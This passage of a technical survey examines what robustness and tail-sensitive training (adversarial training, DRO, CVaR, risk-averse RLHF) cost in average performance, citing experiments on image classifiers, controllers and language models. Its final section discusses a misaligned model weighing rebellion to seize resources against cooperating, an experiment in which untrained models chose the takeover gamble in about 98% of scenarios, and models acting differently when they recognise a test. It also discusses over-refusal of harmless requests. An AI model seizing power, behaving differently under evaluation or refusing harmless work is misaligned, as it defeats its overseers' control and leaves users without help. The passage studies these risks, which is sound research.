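ordinary error + error under attack ≥ share of inputs whose predicted label an allowed change can flip

When a small change to an input flips a classifier's prediction, either the prediction before the change or the one after it must be wrong. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of photographs and small changes can flip its answer on 40%, its error under attack is at least 39%. Making a classifier robust must therefore reduce its accuracy if every highly accurate classifier has many inputs near its decision boundary, where the predicted label changes. If some accurate classifier has most inputs well away from the boundary, the bound does not rule out a classifier that is both accurate and robust. Bahmani cites a study of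 data that vary along only a few underlying dimensions. In that study, the best ordinary classifier becomes almost fully robust, under certain conditions, as the number of features grows.

The dispute is about which situation real photographs are in. People recognize most attacked images easily, so an accurate and fairly robust classifier exists, which supports the more hopeful answer. Several researchers have argued that better definitions of robustness, more data or better training can narrow the gap, and progress over time supports them. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the mean ordinary accuracy of published robust models rose from 84.6% in 2020 to 91.4% in 2024. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, it rose from 60.3% to 77.4%.

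### How large the accuracy gap is

Those figures come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones. Papers on robustness usually report the accuracy of a robust model but not of an ordinary equivalent, so readers can't tell how much the protection reduced accuracy. Bunzel took the robust models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests them all with the same four attacks. The accuracies for ordinary models came from published results, including some for models with the same architecture, or arrangement of layers, as the robust ones.

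| Images and largest allowed change | Mean accuracy, unaltered images | Mean accuracy under attack | Gap to ordinary model with the same architecture | Gap to best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, about 3% per pixel | 87.5% | 53.4% | −7.9 points | −12.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, small total change | 91.8% | 76.4% | −4.0 points | −7.7 points |
| CIFAR-100, about 3% per pixel | 66.6% | 32.1% | −14.0 points | −29.5 points |
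| ImageNet, about 1.6% per pixel | 73.1% | 46.7% | −8.5 points | −17.9 points |

Comparing each robust model with an ordinary model of the same architecture gives a better estimate of how much adversarial training reduces average accuracy, because the best ordinary models also have better designs. But exact matches were available for only 90 of the 186 robust models, including 10 of the 38 on CIFAR-100. The ordinary models' accuracies also come from different papers with different training procedures. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 models used extra training data, and the matching ordinary models generally did not, so the table may understate the reduction.

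Part of the average gap comes from older methods. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models under the 3% limit trail the best ordinary model by 5.9 points, about half the average gap of 12.0. They beat the typical robust model on both measures, so the typical model did not achieve the best available trade-off. On ImageNet, however, the ten most robust models trail by 13.1 points. Better methods have narrowed the gap, but nobody has shown how much further they could narrow it.

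Whether the loss of accuracy on unaltered images is acceptable depends on how often attacks occur. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison correctly classifies 93.6% of unaltered images and 75.3% of attacked ones. The best ordinary model correctly classifies 99.5% of unaltered images, but ordinary networks usually get almost every attacked image wrong. If all mistakes are equally bad, the robust model does better only when attackers alter more than about 7% of the images. For the leading ImageNet model, the threshold is about 16%. If a mistake on an attacked image is ten times as bad as any other, the CIFAR-10 threshold falls to about 0.8%.

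### Whether more compute would close the gap

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested whether robust CIFAR-10 classifiers simply needed to be bigger. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted a formula to the results:

loss = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E

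N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and E is the loss that remains however large N and D become. The other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. The formula also accounts for how realistic the synthetic images are.

The fitted formula showed that earlier researchers had used compute inefficiently by training networks too large for their datasets, so part of the accuracy loss was avoidable. With the same training compute, a network with 79 million parameters beat the previous record-holder, which had 267 million, by about one percentage point of accuracy under attack. The team's best network reached 73.7% accuracy under attack, about three points above that record, and 93.7% on unaltered images.

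But the formula predicts that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%, even with perfect synthetic data. Matching human performance would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end graphics processors by Bartoldson and colleagues' estimate. That is at least a hundred million times the compute used for their best network. The exact figure is very uncertain because it extrapolates far beyond their experiments, which used a little over 10²² operations in total. It is still good evidence that scaling up the methods of 2024 is not a practical solution.

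The 90% ceiling was partly due to a fault in the test. Three members of the research team looked at the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled their best network. Assuming they would have recognized the other 7,371, their average accuracy was 90.5%. With the help of GPT-4's answers, the team judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had made the original subject unrecognizable or turned it into something else, such as a horse that now looked like another animal. Without these images, the network scores 79.5% and people score 96.5%. Three people is a very small sample, but the result suggests that complete robustness to changes of this size is the wrong goal.

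### Uneven accuracy across groups

Reweighting methods such as group DRO are meant to raise accuracy for the group on which a model does worst, without altering the images. Sagawa and colleagues reported in 2019 that combining group DRO with stronger regularization, which keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely, raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 points on two image tasks and one language task while average accuracy stayed high.

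When the training examples have no group labels, average accuracy can fall much more. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, trained models with CVaR and with DRO based on the chi-squared divergence. The models had to predict whether a person in a photograph has blond hair (CelebA), whether an online comment is toxic (CivilComments), and whether a defendant will reoffend (COMPAS). They also tested their own variant, DORO, which ignores a small share of the highest losses in each batch because they may come from faulty data. Each cell below gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy.

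| Training method | CelebA | CivilComments | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% / 53.9% | 92.0% / 64.6% | 69.3% / 68.8% |
| CVaR | 82.8% / 66.4% | 89.1% / 63.9% | 68.5% / 68.2% |
| Chi-squared DRO | 83.9% / 67.8% | 90.1% / 65.6% | 67.9% / 67.3% |
| Chi-squared DORO | 82.2% / 68.3% | 90.1% / 67.2% | 69.6% / 69.2% |

On CelebA, CVaR training lowered average accuracy by 12.2 points and raised worst-group accuracy by 12.5 points, which a developer who cares a great deal about that group might accept. On COMPAS, CVaR did worse than ordinary training on both measures, and on CivilComments it lost about three points of average accuracy with no detectable gain in the worst group. Because the models gained no protection on these two tasks, their losses don't show how much average accuracy protection requires. On CivilComments, combining CVaR with DORO raised worst-group accuracy to 68.0%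 and left average accuracy only 1.6 points below that of ordinary training, so much of the average accuracy that plain CVaR lost on this task was avoidable.

These results probably overstate how well all the tail-sensitive methods perform. Zhai and colleagues saved many versions of each model during training and kept the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on held-out data, which required group labels. They tried several ways of choosing without labels and found none satisfactory. The choice of version matters because tail-sensitive training was unstable. On CelebA, the standard deviation of average accuracy across passes through the data was 11.5 points under CVaR, compared with 0.7 under ordinary training. A developer without labels could easily pick a version much worse than those in the table.

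### When the losses have light tails

Duchi and Namkoong suggest that robustness costs little when losses have light tails, meaning that very high losses are rare and not far above the mean. A short argument for CVaR shows why. A system's CVaR is never below its mean loss. If training succeeds in finding the system with the lowest CVaR, then

mean loss of the CVaR-trained system ≤ its CVaR ≤ CVaR of the ordinary system

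So CVaR training can't raise the mean loss by more than the gap between the ordinary system's CVaR and its mean loss. If the ordinary system has a mean loss of 2 and a CVaR of 2.3, the increase is at most 0.3. The increase can be much smaller than the gap. System A, with a mean loss of 1.98 and a CVaR of 20.6, has a gap of 18.6, but replacing it with B raises the mean loss by only 0.18.

Tail-sensitive training can sometimes protect against large errors without reducing average performance. Suppose the quantity to be predicted is a linear function of the inputs plus noise, and the noise is symmetric with a single peak. Then the true coefficients give the lowest probability of exceeding any given size of error, so they are the best choice for the mean, for CVaR at every α and for every DRO objective that Duchi and Namkoong study. Tail-sensitive training may still need more data to estimate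 those coefficients equally well.

In their experiments on real data, DRO mostly caused only small losses in average performance. When they predicted violent crime rates from 122 attributes of American communities, stronger DRO slowly raised the median error and reduced the largest errors. In another experiment, a classifier had five guesses to identify the breed of the dog in each photograph, out of 120 breeds. DRO raised accuracy on the hardest breed from 3% to 17% and overall accuracy from 28% to 38%. They suspect that DRO acted as a form of regularization here. If so, the ordinary classifier was a weak baseline, and comparing DRO with it could hide a loss in average accuracy.

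### Controllers

A controller, such as the software that moves a robot, chooses a long sequence of actions. Researchers usually measure its performance by its return, the total reward over an episode, and record harm separately as a cost. *BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) compared seven training methods on five simulated tasks, with five training runs for each combination (175 in all). In three tasks a robot navigates to a goal, presses buttons or pushes an object, and in the other two it learns to hop or walk. Forceful movements add a small amount to the cost, and an occasional large amount is added when the robot's sensor readings go beyond a threshold.

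Three of the methods, including PPO-Lagrangian, only limit the mean cost. The paper's own method, BCPPO, also limits the mean cost, but it trains five separate cost predictors and discourages actions for which their predictions differ. The predictions tend to differ more in situations missing from the training data, so BCPPO is cautious, but it does not optimize CVaR directly. The comparison also includes a version of PPO that gives extra weight to high-cost episodes, and WCSAC, which estimates the distribution of costs and limits its CVaR. Each cell below gives return, mean cost and CVaR at α = 5%, averaged over five runs.

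| Method | Navigate | Push | Hop | Walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 18.8 / 1.46 / 2.01 | 0.41 / 0.44 / 1.33 | 3,498 / 0.089 / 0.099 | 3,943 / 0.48 / 0.54 |
| CVaR-weighted PPO | 17.1 / 0.02 / 0.05 | 0.19 / 0.13 / 0.28 | 607 / 0.008 / 0.009 | 910 / 0.03 / 0.07 |
| BCPPO | 17.4 / 0.12 / 0.17 | 0.72 / 0.10 / 0.20 | 773 / 0.012 / 0.013 | 1,287 / 0.12 / 0.16 |
| WCSAC | −0.01 / 0.01 / 0.01 | −2.25 / 0.61 / 1.08 | 3,129 / 0.010 / 0.016 | −195 / 3.91 / 4.44 |

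The loss in average return varies widely between tasks. On the navigation task, CVaR-weighted PPO's return was 9% lower than PPO-Lagrangian's, and its CVaR was 97% lower. On the pushing task, BCPPO had both the highest return and the lowest CVaR of all seven methods. On the walking task, BCPPO's CVaR was 71% lower than PPO-Lagrangian's, but its return was also 67% lower.

On the hopping task, the last small reduction in CVaR came with a large loss of return. WCSAC had a CVaR of 0.016, compared with 0.099 for PPO-Lagrangian, and its return was about 11% lower. BCPPO's CVaR was only slightly lower than WCSAC's, at 0.013, but its return was less than a quarter of WCSAC's. On the navigation task, WCSAC had the lowest CVaR of any method but a return of about zero, so ranking the methods by CVaR alone would have put a useless controller first.

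We can't tell from these numbers how much of the difference comes from attention to the tail. On the navigation task, PPO-Lagrangian's mean cost was about 12 times BCPPO's, so the methods also differed in how strictly they controlled cost overall. A fair test would compare them at the same mean cost, but Hou and colleagues did not retune the methods or vary the cost limits. On the walking task, BCPPO's penalty for disagreement was active in only 0.1% of the recorded updates, so it probably doesn't explain the result there. The experiment does show that limiting mean cost doesn't always limit tail cost to the same level. In 18 of the 175 runs, the final controller met the limit on mean cost, but its CVaR exceeded that limit.

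The statistical evidence is also thin. Across the five runs on the navigation task, BCPPO's return has a standard deviation of 6.5, and its CVaR of 0.17 has a standard deviation of 0.36. Each trained controller faced only 20 test episodes, so its CVaR at α = 5% is the cost of its worst episode. No rival had both a higher average return and a lower average CVaR than BCPPO on any task, and BCPPO was at least as good on both measures in 13 of 30 comparisons. But the 95% confidence intervals favoured it on both measures in only three of those 13, and the intervals are not adjusted for the number of comparisons.

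### What makes the price high or low

Tail-sensitive training lowers average performance most when a change to the system that helps some cases harms others. In one of Duchi and Namkoong's simulations, a feature's effect is stronger by 1 in the 5% of cases where that feature exceeds 1.645, but a linear model has to use the same coefficient everywhere. Ordinary training raises the coefficient by about 0.22, which gives a mean loss of 0.09 overall and 1.34 in the rare cases. Raising it by 0.5 instead reduces the mean loss in the rare cases to 0.55 but increases the overall mean to 0.13.

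A model with enough capacity to switch to a different coefficient above 1.645 could avoid this sacrifice. It would fit both kinds of case and reduce both losses to the noise level, about 0.005. But capacity helps only when the inputs reveal which kind of case the system is facing. In the example with 10,000 weak features, an attacked case can look exactly like an unattacked case with the opposite label, so even a model with unlimited capacity can't classify both correctly. Larger models also need more data. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that developers of robust classifiers should increase model size and dataset size at roughly the same rate, provided that the synthetic images are of high quality.

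The size of the protected set matters just as much. Suppose the adversary in the weak-feature example can change each feature by only 0.01 instead of 0.06. The average of the weak features then falls from 0.03 to 0.02, and the ordinary classifier is still right 97.7% of the time, compared with 95% for the robust classifier. The ordinary classifier remains better under attack until the allowed change reaches about 0.014. A developer who protects against larger changes than an attacker can make may therefore give up accuracy without gaining any protection.

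In theory, a smaller α protects smaller groups by focusing CVaR on a narrower tail. Zhai and colleagues found that average accuracy on CelebA generally fell as α became smaller. The smallest group made up about 0.8% of the data, so in theory α should be 0.8%, but worst-group accuracy was highest at much larger values, such as 25% for CVaR with DORO.

Some DRO sets also require far more data. For the chi-squared divergence, Duchi and Namkoong prove that the shortfall from the best attainable worst-case loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the shortfall therefore takes about four times as many examples. With a more permissive divergence, which allows more weight on rare cases, the rate can slow to 1/n^(1/3), and halving the shortfall takes eight times as many. They also prove that no other training method can achieve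 a better rate in general.

The value of the protection depends on whether the training data contain enough examples from the tail. Duchi and Namkoong trained classifiers on 60,000 images of digits, nearly all handwritten and the rest typewritten, then measured errors on typewritten digits.

| Typewritten share of training data | Error with ordinary training | Error with DRO | Share of errors removed |
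|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17.4% | 16.8% | 3% |
| 0.1% | 12.1% | 10.4% | 14% |
| 1% | 6.0% | 5.2% | 14% |
| 10% | 2.1% | 0.6% | 71% |

DRO lowered accuracy on handwritten digits by at most 0.1 to 0.2 points in every case. With no typewritten examples in training, it helped very little, and errors on typewritten sixes rose from 35.6% to 38.4%. Collecting examples helped far more than changing the objective. Ordinary training with 60 typewritten images of each digit, or 1% of the data, had an error rate of 6.0%, compared with 10.4% for DRO with six of each.

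## What does tail-sensitive fine-tuning gain and cost in language models?

A photograph of a landbird has a correct label, so a program can easily calculate the loss on it. A language model's answer usually has no single correct version, and developers have to find another way to score it. The most common one is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. If it gives two answers the scores r₁ and r₂, its estimate of the probability that people prefer the first is

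exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

A lead of one point therefore means 73%, and a lead of three points means 95%. The language model then writes answers of its own, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Because a reward model can be wrong, a penalty keeps the language model close to a reference model, usually its own earlier version:

maximize the mean of { reward − β × log(p_new / p_reference) }

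p_new and p_reference are the probabilities the new and reference models assign to the answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. High rewards are good, so "tail" means the low end of the reward distribution.

### How safe answers can offset harmful ones

RLHF maximizes a mean, so it has the usual weakness against rare failures. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds a cost model that scores harmfulness separately, and it limits the mean cost:

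maximize the mean reward, subject to mean cost ≤ d

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, object that very safe answers can offset harmful ones under such a limit. Suppose d is 0 and a model gives 98 safe answers with a cost of −0.5 each and two harmful answers with a cost of 40 each. The mean cost is 0.31, which breaks the limit. The developers could fix the harmful answers, or they could make the other 98 slightly more cautious. If those 98 then cost −1 each, the mean falls to −0.18 and the model passes with both harmful answers unchanged. CVaR at α = 5% is still 15.4, so a limit of 0 on CVaR would reject the model.

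Whether safe answers can offset harmful ones depends on the scale of the costs. If every safe answer had a cost of 0 and every harmful answer a cost of 1, safe answers could not offset harmful ones, and the mean cost would be the probability of harm. But a rude remark would then count as much as instructions for making a poison. CVaR lets developers keep a graded scale because it excludes safe answers outside the tail.

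### Risk-averse RLHF

Chaudhary and colleagues change RLHF so that it learns only from the worst answers in each batch. Their method needs just one reward model. In the main experiments, each training round works as follows:

1. The language model writes one continuation for each of 128 prompts.
2. The reward model scores the continuations.
3. The program ranks the continuations by score and discards all but the lowest.
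4. It updates the language model on the ones it kept, with the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model.

The program updates the model with a standard method called proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO compares each answer's reward with the predicted reward, makes better-than-expected answers more likely and worse-than-expected ones less likely, and limits how far a single update can go. The program also raises β when the model has moved further from the reference than a set target and lowers it when the model has stayed closer.

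Training on the worst answers from the start would cause a problem. The model has to learn how to turn a hostile opening into an acceptable text, and it can't learn this from a batch that contains only failures. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore begin with a model that they have already fine-tuned on positive or non-toxic text, and they shrink the kept share gradually. After i₀ rounds on full batches, the share kept in round i is

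max(α, 1 − K × (i − i₀))

where K is the amount by which the share falls each round. For film reviews, α was 40% and training lasted 194 rounds. The program used all 128 continuations for the first 30 rounds, then dropped about one more every two rounds until it reached 52 in round 185. It therefore trained at the full severity only in the last ten rounds or so, and averaged over the whole run it kept about 73% of the continuations. For toxic comments α was 20%, and the program ended up keeping 26 of the 128.

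The method adds little computation, since it only has to sort the scores. But it wastes the time used to generate the continuations it discards.

The program ranks answers to different prompts against each other, so it trains on the joint tail. With one answer per prompt, the lowest scores will mostly come from the most hostile prompts.

### What GPT-2 and GPT-J gained and lost

The main experiments used GPT-2, a model with 117 million parameters, on three text-completion tasks. The first was to finish a film review in a positive tone, given its opening. The other two were to continue Wikipedia discussion comments and passages of web text without being toxic. Existing sentiment and toxicity classifiers served as reward models.

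The table gives the mean score on the hardest prompts and, for film reviews, the perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a fixed set of real, positive reviews. Lower perplexity is better. A perplexity of 44 means the model is as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among 44 equally likely options.

| Model | Film reviews, tail score | Film reviews, perplexity | Wikipedia comments, tail score | Web text, tail score |
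|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | −2.61 | 44.0 | 0.35 | 1.66 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | −2.47 | 39.6 | 0.53 | 1.15 |
| After RLHF | −1.16 | 44.3 | 1.69 | 2.56 |
| After risk-averse RLHF | −0.44 | 47.4 | 2.06 | 2.83 |

On film reviews, risk-averse RLHF raised the tail score from −1.16 to −0.44 and increased perplexity by about 7%. Chaudhary and colleagues trained three models with each method. The evidence is stronger for the rise in perplexity, which is more than five times its standard error, than for the gain in tail score, which is only about twice its standard error. The gains on the two toxicity tasks are smaller but vary much less between runs.

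Average reward did not fall. In a single run on web text, the mean score over all prompts was 4.29 after RLHF and 4.58 after risk-averse RLHF. In a single run on film reviews with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the mean score also rose, from 1.01 to 1.24. The tail score rose from −1.51 to −1.11, while perplexity rose from 22.1 to 23.0. A 24-hour limit on computing time ended the GPT-J run after 70% of the training data, and Chaudhary and colleagues used a fine-tuned GPT-2 as the reference model because they lacked memory.

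If risk-averse RLHF beats ordinary RLHF on both the mean and the tail, then ordinary RLHF had not reached the trade-off frontier. Much of its training may have gone to reviews that were already positive and had little room to improve. Another possibility is that risk-averse training moved the model further from the reference model. Chaudhary and colleagues suggest that more aggressive adjustments explain the higher perplexity, which would fit this second explanation. If it is right, ordinary RLHF with a weaker penalty for moving away from the reference might have gained as much. Distinguishing the two explanations would require comparing the methods at equal distance from the reference.

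The quality of the text suffers, which the reward does not measure. In one of the published examples, the prompt is a review that calls a film awful and its plot stupid, then breaks off after "The acting". The risk-averse model continues with "was fantastic and I loved", which contradicts the rest of the review. The sentiment classifier still scores this at 0.69, compared with −1.50 for the continuation from ordinary RLHF. The model did not simply repeat a word such as "great" to raise its score, and the variety of its vocabulary barely changed.

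A smaller α made the trade-off steeper. The three models below had the same schedule except for α, and their scores are averages over 5,000 test prompts.

| α | Mean sentiment score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.57 | 46.3 |
| 30% | 1.74 | 47.5 |
| 20% | 1.76 | 48.6 |

Going from 40% to 30% raised the score by 0.17 and perplexity by about 1.2. Going from 30% to 20% raised the score by only 0.02, while perplexity rose by nearly as much as before. Perplexity varied by about 0.9 between identical runs of the risk-averse method, so the exact trade-off is uncertain.

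The tail in these results is a set of prompts. For film reviews, it consists of the prompts that the classifier scored at −2.5 or below before any model had continued them. The tail score is the mean over all continuations of those prompts, so a very good continuation can offset a very bad one, a weakness that Chaudhary and colleagues also criticize in Safe RLHF. A rare, terrible continuation of a friendly prompt doesn't enter the tail score. The results show that training on the worst answers helps a model cope with difficult prompts, but not that its worst answers became rarer or less severe.

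GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-J (2021) are tiny by 2026 standards. Chaudhary and colleagues had them complete text, and note that they did not test question answering. A modern assistant has far more abilities that fine-tuning could weaken, and it can also refuse a request, which a review-completing model cannot do.

### Choosing α after training

Risk-averse RLHF produces a model for one value of α, so a developer who wants a different value has to train again. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a single model that takes α as an input, so the user can set it for each request.

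In each training round, the program draws eight prompts, gives each a value of α from 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, and has the model write 32 answers to every prompt. A small extra network predicts the threshold η for that prompt and that α. Training then replaces each answer's reward G, from which the program has already subtracted the penalty for leaving the reference model, with

η − (η − G)₊ / α

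This is the CVaR formula rewritten for rewards. If η is 2, answers with rewards of 3 and 5 both count as 2, because improving answers outside the tail earns no credit. An answer with a reward of 1 counts as −8 at α = 10% but as about 0.9 at α = 90%. The threshold network raises η when fewer than a share α of the answers fall below it, and lowers η when more do. Unlike Chaudhary and colleagues' program, this one also learns from the good answers, making them more likely than the ones below the threshold.

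A small network uses the value of α to mix five sets of small corrections to the model's weights, which changes the model's behaviour. For Pythia-70M, the 70-million-parameter model in the main experiments, this added about 1% to the parameter count and 8% to the training time of a single risk-averse model. Writing the desired α into the prompt worked less well, even when Liu and colleagues trained the model to follow it.

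The tests covered film reviews, toxic web text and a set of requests, such as how to poison one's boss, that invite harmful answers in 19 categories. Liu and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each prompt, averaged the scores of the worst fraction α, and then averaged over prompts. This per-prompt tail can miss prompts on which the model always fails. Chaudhary and colleagues instead train on the joint tail.

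Two of the baselines help show how much average performance is lost by protecting against the worst cases. Liu and colleagues trained both with ordinary risk-averse RLHF, one at α = 10% and the other at α = 90%, which is close to training for the average. Each cell gives the mean score over the worst 20% of answers, then over the worst 80%. Higher scores are better on all three tasks.

| Task | Trained at α = 10% | Trained at α = 90% |
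|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment, film reviews | 0.66 / 0.79 | 0.29 / 0.89 |
| Harm score, harmful requests | 8.48 / 9.14 | 5.57 / 8.74 |
| Toxicity score, web text | −0.105 / −0.086 | −0.292 / −0.094 |

On film reviews, the strict model is ahead by 0.37 on the worst 20% of answers and behind by 0.10 on the worst 80%. The evidence for that loss is weak, because the standard deviation across the five training runs is about 0.25 for each model, which makes the difference of 0.10 smaller than its own standard error. On the other two tasks, the strict model does at least as well even on the worst 80%, so protection did not reduce performance by these measures.

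A more serious problem with that result is that the film-review figures cannot all be correct. The score is a probability, so no answer can score above 1. Liu and colleagues report that the worst 60% of answers from the model trained at α = 90% average 0.69. Even if every answer in the next fifth scored 1, the worst 80% would average only (3 × 0.69 + 1)/4, or 0.77. The reported figure is 0.89. A value of 0.77 would be below the strict model's 0.79, which would remove the only sign of a trade-off. Some harm scores are also inconsistent. For a baseline trained at α = 70%, the reported averages imply a mean of 12.6 for the third-worst fifth of answers and 10.3 for the fourth-worst, but the answers are sorted from worst to best, so the fourth-worst fifth should score at least as high as the third-worst.

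An appendix repeats the experiment on harmful requests with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model more than 100 times as large as Pythia-70M. The strict baseline scores 8.59 on the worst 20% and 9.25 on the worst 80%, and the baseline trained at α = 90% scores 5.68 and 8.86. Every figure for these two baselines, including those for the worst 40% and 60%, is 0.11 or 0.12 higher than with Pythia-70M. With Pythia-2.8B, which has 2.8 billion parameters, every figure is exactly 0.05 higher than with Pythia-70M. Separate training runs on models of such different sizes would not be expected to differ by a nearly constant amount, so the results for the larger models don't count as independent evidence.

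The results for the adjustable model suggest that changing α has an effect. When Liu and colleagues raised α from 16% to 46%, the harm score for the worst 20% of answers to the harmful requests fell from 8.55 to 6.12. They also report that the adjustable model comes close to models trained separately for each α. On the worst 20% of answers, for instance, it scores 8.54 and the specialized model scores 8.58. Given the faults in the baselines, these comparisons should carry little weight until someone repeats them.

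None of the scores measures helpfulness. The harm score comes from a model that rates only how harmful an answer is, so a system that refused every request could score very well. Liu and colleagues say they made α adjustable mainly because a strict α may make a model needlessly unhelpful in casual conversation or creative writing, but they did not test whether it does. They had a second language model, Gemma 4, judge the answers to check that the gains were not specific to the original scorer, but on the harmful requests it also rated only safety.

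### Preference optimization and high-confidence limits

*Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds on direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The method aligns the model first for helpfulness and then for safety. It differs from the methods above mainly by applying the risk measure at every token (a word or part of a word) instead of once to the finished answer.

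This nested risk can be much stricter than the ordinary kind. Suppose an answer has two steps, and each adds a cost of 1 with probability one half. The total cost is 0, 1 or 2, with a mean of 1, and its CVaR at α = 50% is 1.5. Nested CVaR averages only the worst half of outcomes at each step, which gives 1 per step and 2 in total. With ten steps, the ordinary CVaR is about 6.2 and the nested one is 10, the highest cost possible. An α that sounds moderate for a whole answer can therefore be extreme when training applies it token by token.

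Zhang and colleagues accept this caution because nested measures make the calculation manageable. The program can compute the risk of an unfinished answer from the risk of each possible next token. It can't do this when the tail is defined over finished answers. They also want to limit the harm safety training does to a model's reasoning when it moves the model too far from the reference model. They report high helpfulness and strong safety on several sets of harmful prompts.

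Developers estimate a model's mean cost from a sample of its answers, so an unsafe model can look acceptable by chance. To account for this, a high-confidence safety constraint requires them to approve a model only if an upper confidence bound on its mean cost is below the limit. If no model passes, they release none.

The model with 98% of answers at −1 and 2% at 40 has a true mean of −0.18. If a sample of 1,000 answers has exactly this mean, the upper 95% bound is about 0.12, so the model fails a limit of 0. With 10,000 answers and the same sample mean, the bound falls to about −0.09 and the model passes, although it is just as likely to give a harmful answer. The larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the mean, but a limit on the mean still lets safe answers offset harmful ones. Developers who also want protection against severe answers would have to put the confidence bound on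 CVaR or on the probability of harm.

### Over-refusal and lost ability

Safety training can make a model refuse harmless requests or answer them too cautiously to be useful. Zhang and colleagues write that Safe RLHF, which limits the mean cost, often has this effect. Over-refusal is therefore already a problem in ordinary safety training, and not all of it can be attributed to a tail-sensitive objective.

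There is good reason to expect that such an objective could make it worse. Suppose a user asks a harmless medical question. A full answer has a loss of 1 in 95% of cases and 7 in the other 5%, when it contains a mistake. A refusal always has a loss of 4, because it leaves the user without help. The full answer is better on average, with a mean loss of 1.3. But its CVaR is 4 at α = 10% and 7 at α = 5%, so for any α below 10%, a model that minimizes CVaR for each prompt would refuse, even though the loss counts unhelpfulness. If the loss counted only harm, refusing would be best at every α.

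Chaudhary and colleagues' experiments could not show whether tail-sensitive training makes a model refuse too many harmless requests, because a model that completes film reviews has no requests to refuse. Liu and colleagues could not measure this either, because they used harmful requests, which are usually right to refuse. A suitable test would use harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to kill a process on a computer. It would compare the refusal rates of a model trained on the mean and one trained on the tail when both are equally good at declining real attacks. The nearest evidence is from Redwood's story filter, which rejected about a quarter of harmless continuations, but that was a separate classifier set to be very cautious.

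In the GPT-2 results, perplexity on film reviews was 39.6 after supervised fine-tuning, 44.3 after ordinary RLHF and 47.4 after risk-averse RLHF. Ordinary RLHF therefore accounts for roughly 60% of the loss in fluency relative to the supervised model, and the added attention to bad answers accounts for the other 40%. Comparing a tail-trained model with the original overestimates the loss caused by the tail objective, so a model that had ordinary safety training is a better baseline.

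Perplexity is a poor measure of reasoning. A model can get slightly worse at predicting film reviews without getting worse at algebra, and vice versa. GPT-2 and Pythia-70M are too weak at reasoning for a loss of that ability to be measurable, so the experiments don't show how much reasoning ability a capable model would lose in exchange for better performance on the worst cases.

### Risk-averse training and risk-averse models

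People also call a model "risk-averse" when it makes cautious choices itself, which is different from having a risk-averse training objective. In risk-averse RLHF, the developers are being cautious when they decide that bad answers should count for more, and the finished model may never face a choice between gambles. A developer can also train a model to prefer safe bets without a risk-averse objective, by minimizing the ordinary mean loss on examples of such choices.

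Some AI safety researchers want models to have this preference as a backup in case the models' goals turn out to be wrong. A model with bad goals might weigh a small but fairly certain reward for cooperating with people against a small chance of seizing enormous resources. Suppose cooperation brings 10 units of resources with 90% probability, and rebellion brings 10,000 units with 20% probability. A model that values every unit equally would rebel, because the expected gain is 2,000 units from rebellion and only 9 from cooperation.

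Mild risk aversion would not change this. If the model values x units at √x, cooperation is worth about 2.8 and rebellion 20. For cooperation to be worth more, the value has to level off as x grows. With a value of 1 − exp(−x/10), which never exceeds 1, cooperation is worth about 0.57 and rebellion 0.20, so the model cooperates.

Developers can't safely offer a model real chances to seize huge resources during training, so they would have to train it on small gambles and hope that its caution carries over to large ones. In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on gambles with prizes of up to $100, then tested it on written scenarios with sums around 10⁷⁰ dollars. Such sums make no sense as money, so the prompts told the model to treat them as representing resources, with 10⁷⁰ dollars buying 10⁶⁰ times what $10 billion buys today.

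| Training on small gambles | Share of very-high-stakes scenarios in which the model cooperated |
|---|---|
| None | about 2% |
| Changing the model's internal activity as it runs (activation steering) | 39% |
| Direct preference optimization | 52% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 70% |

The researchers found similar results in two other sizes of Qwen3 and in models from Google and Meta. The caution also partly carried over to choices about computing time, lives saved and a user's money. The models' scores on MMLU-Redux, a general-knowledge exam, did not fall significantly. But the exam does not test whether they became too cautious in ordinary tasks where a reasonable gamble is the right choice.

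The scenarios were also multiple-choice questions about imaginary prizes. A model that picks the cautious option in these questions may act differently when it has tools and a real opportunity. It may also adjust its answer if it recognizes the question as a test.

Even taken at face value, 70% is a poor rate for a safeguard. A model that faced ten such choices, each with an independent 30% chance of going wrong, would have about a 97% chance of choosing to rebel at least once.

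## Why can a tail-sensitive objective fail to reduce severe failures?

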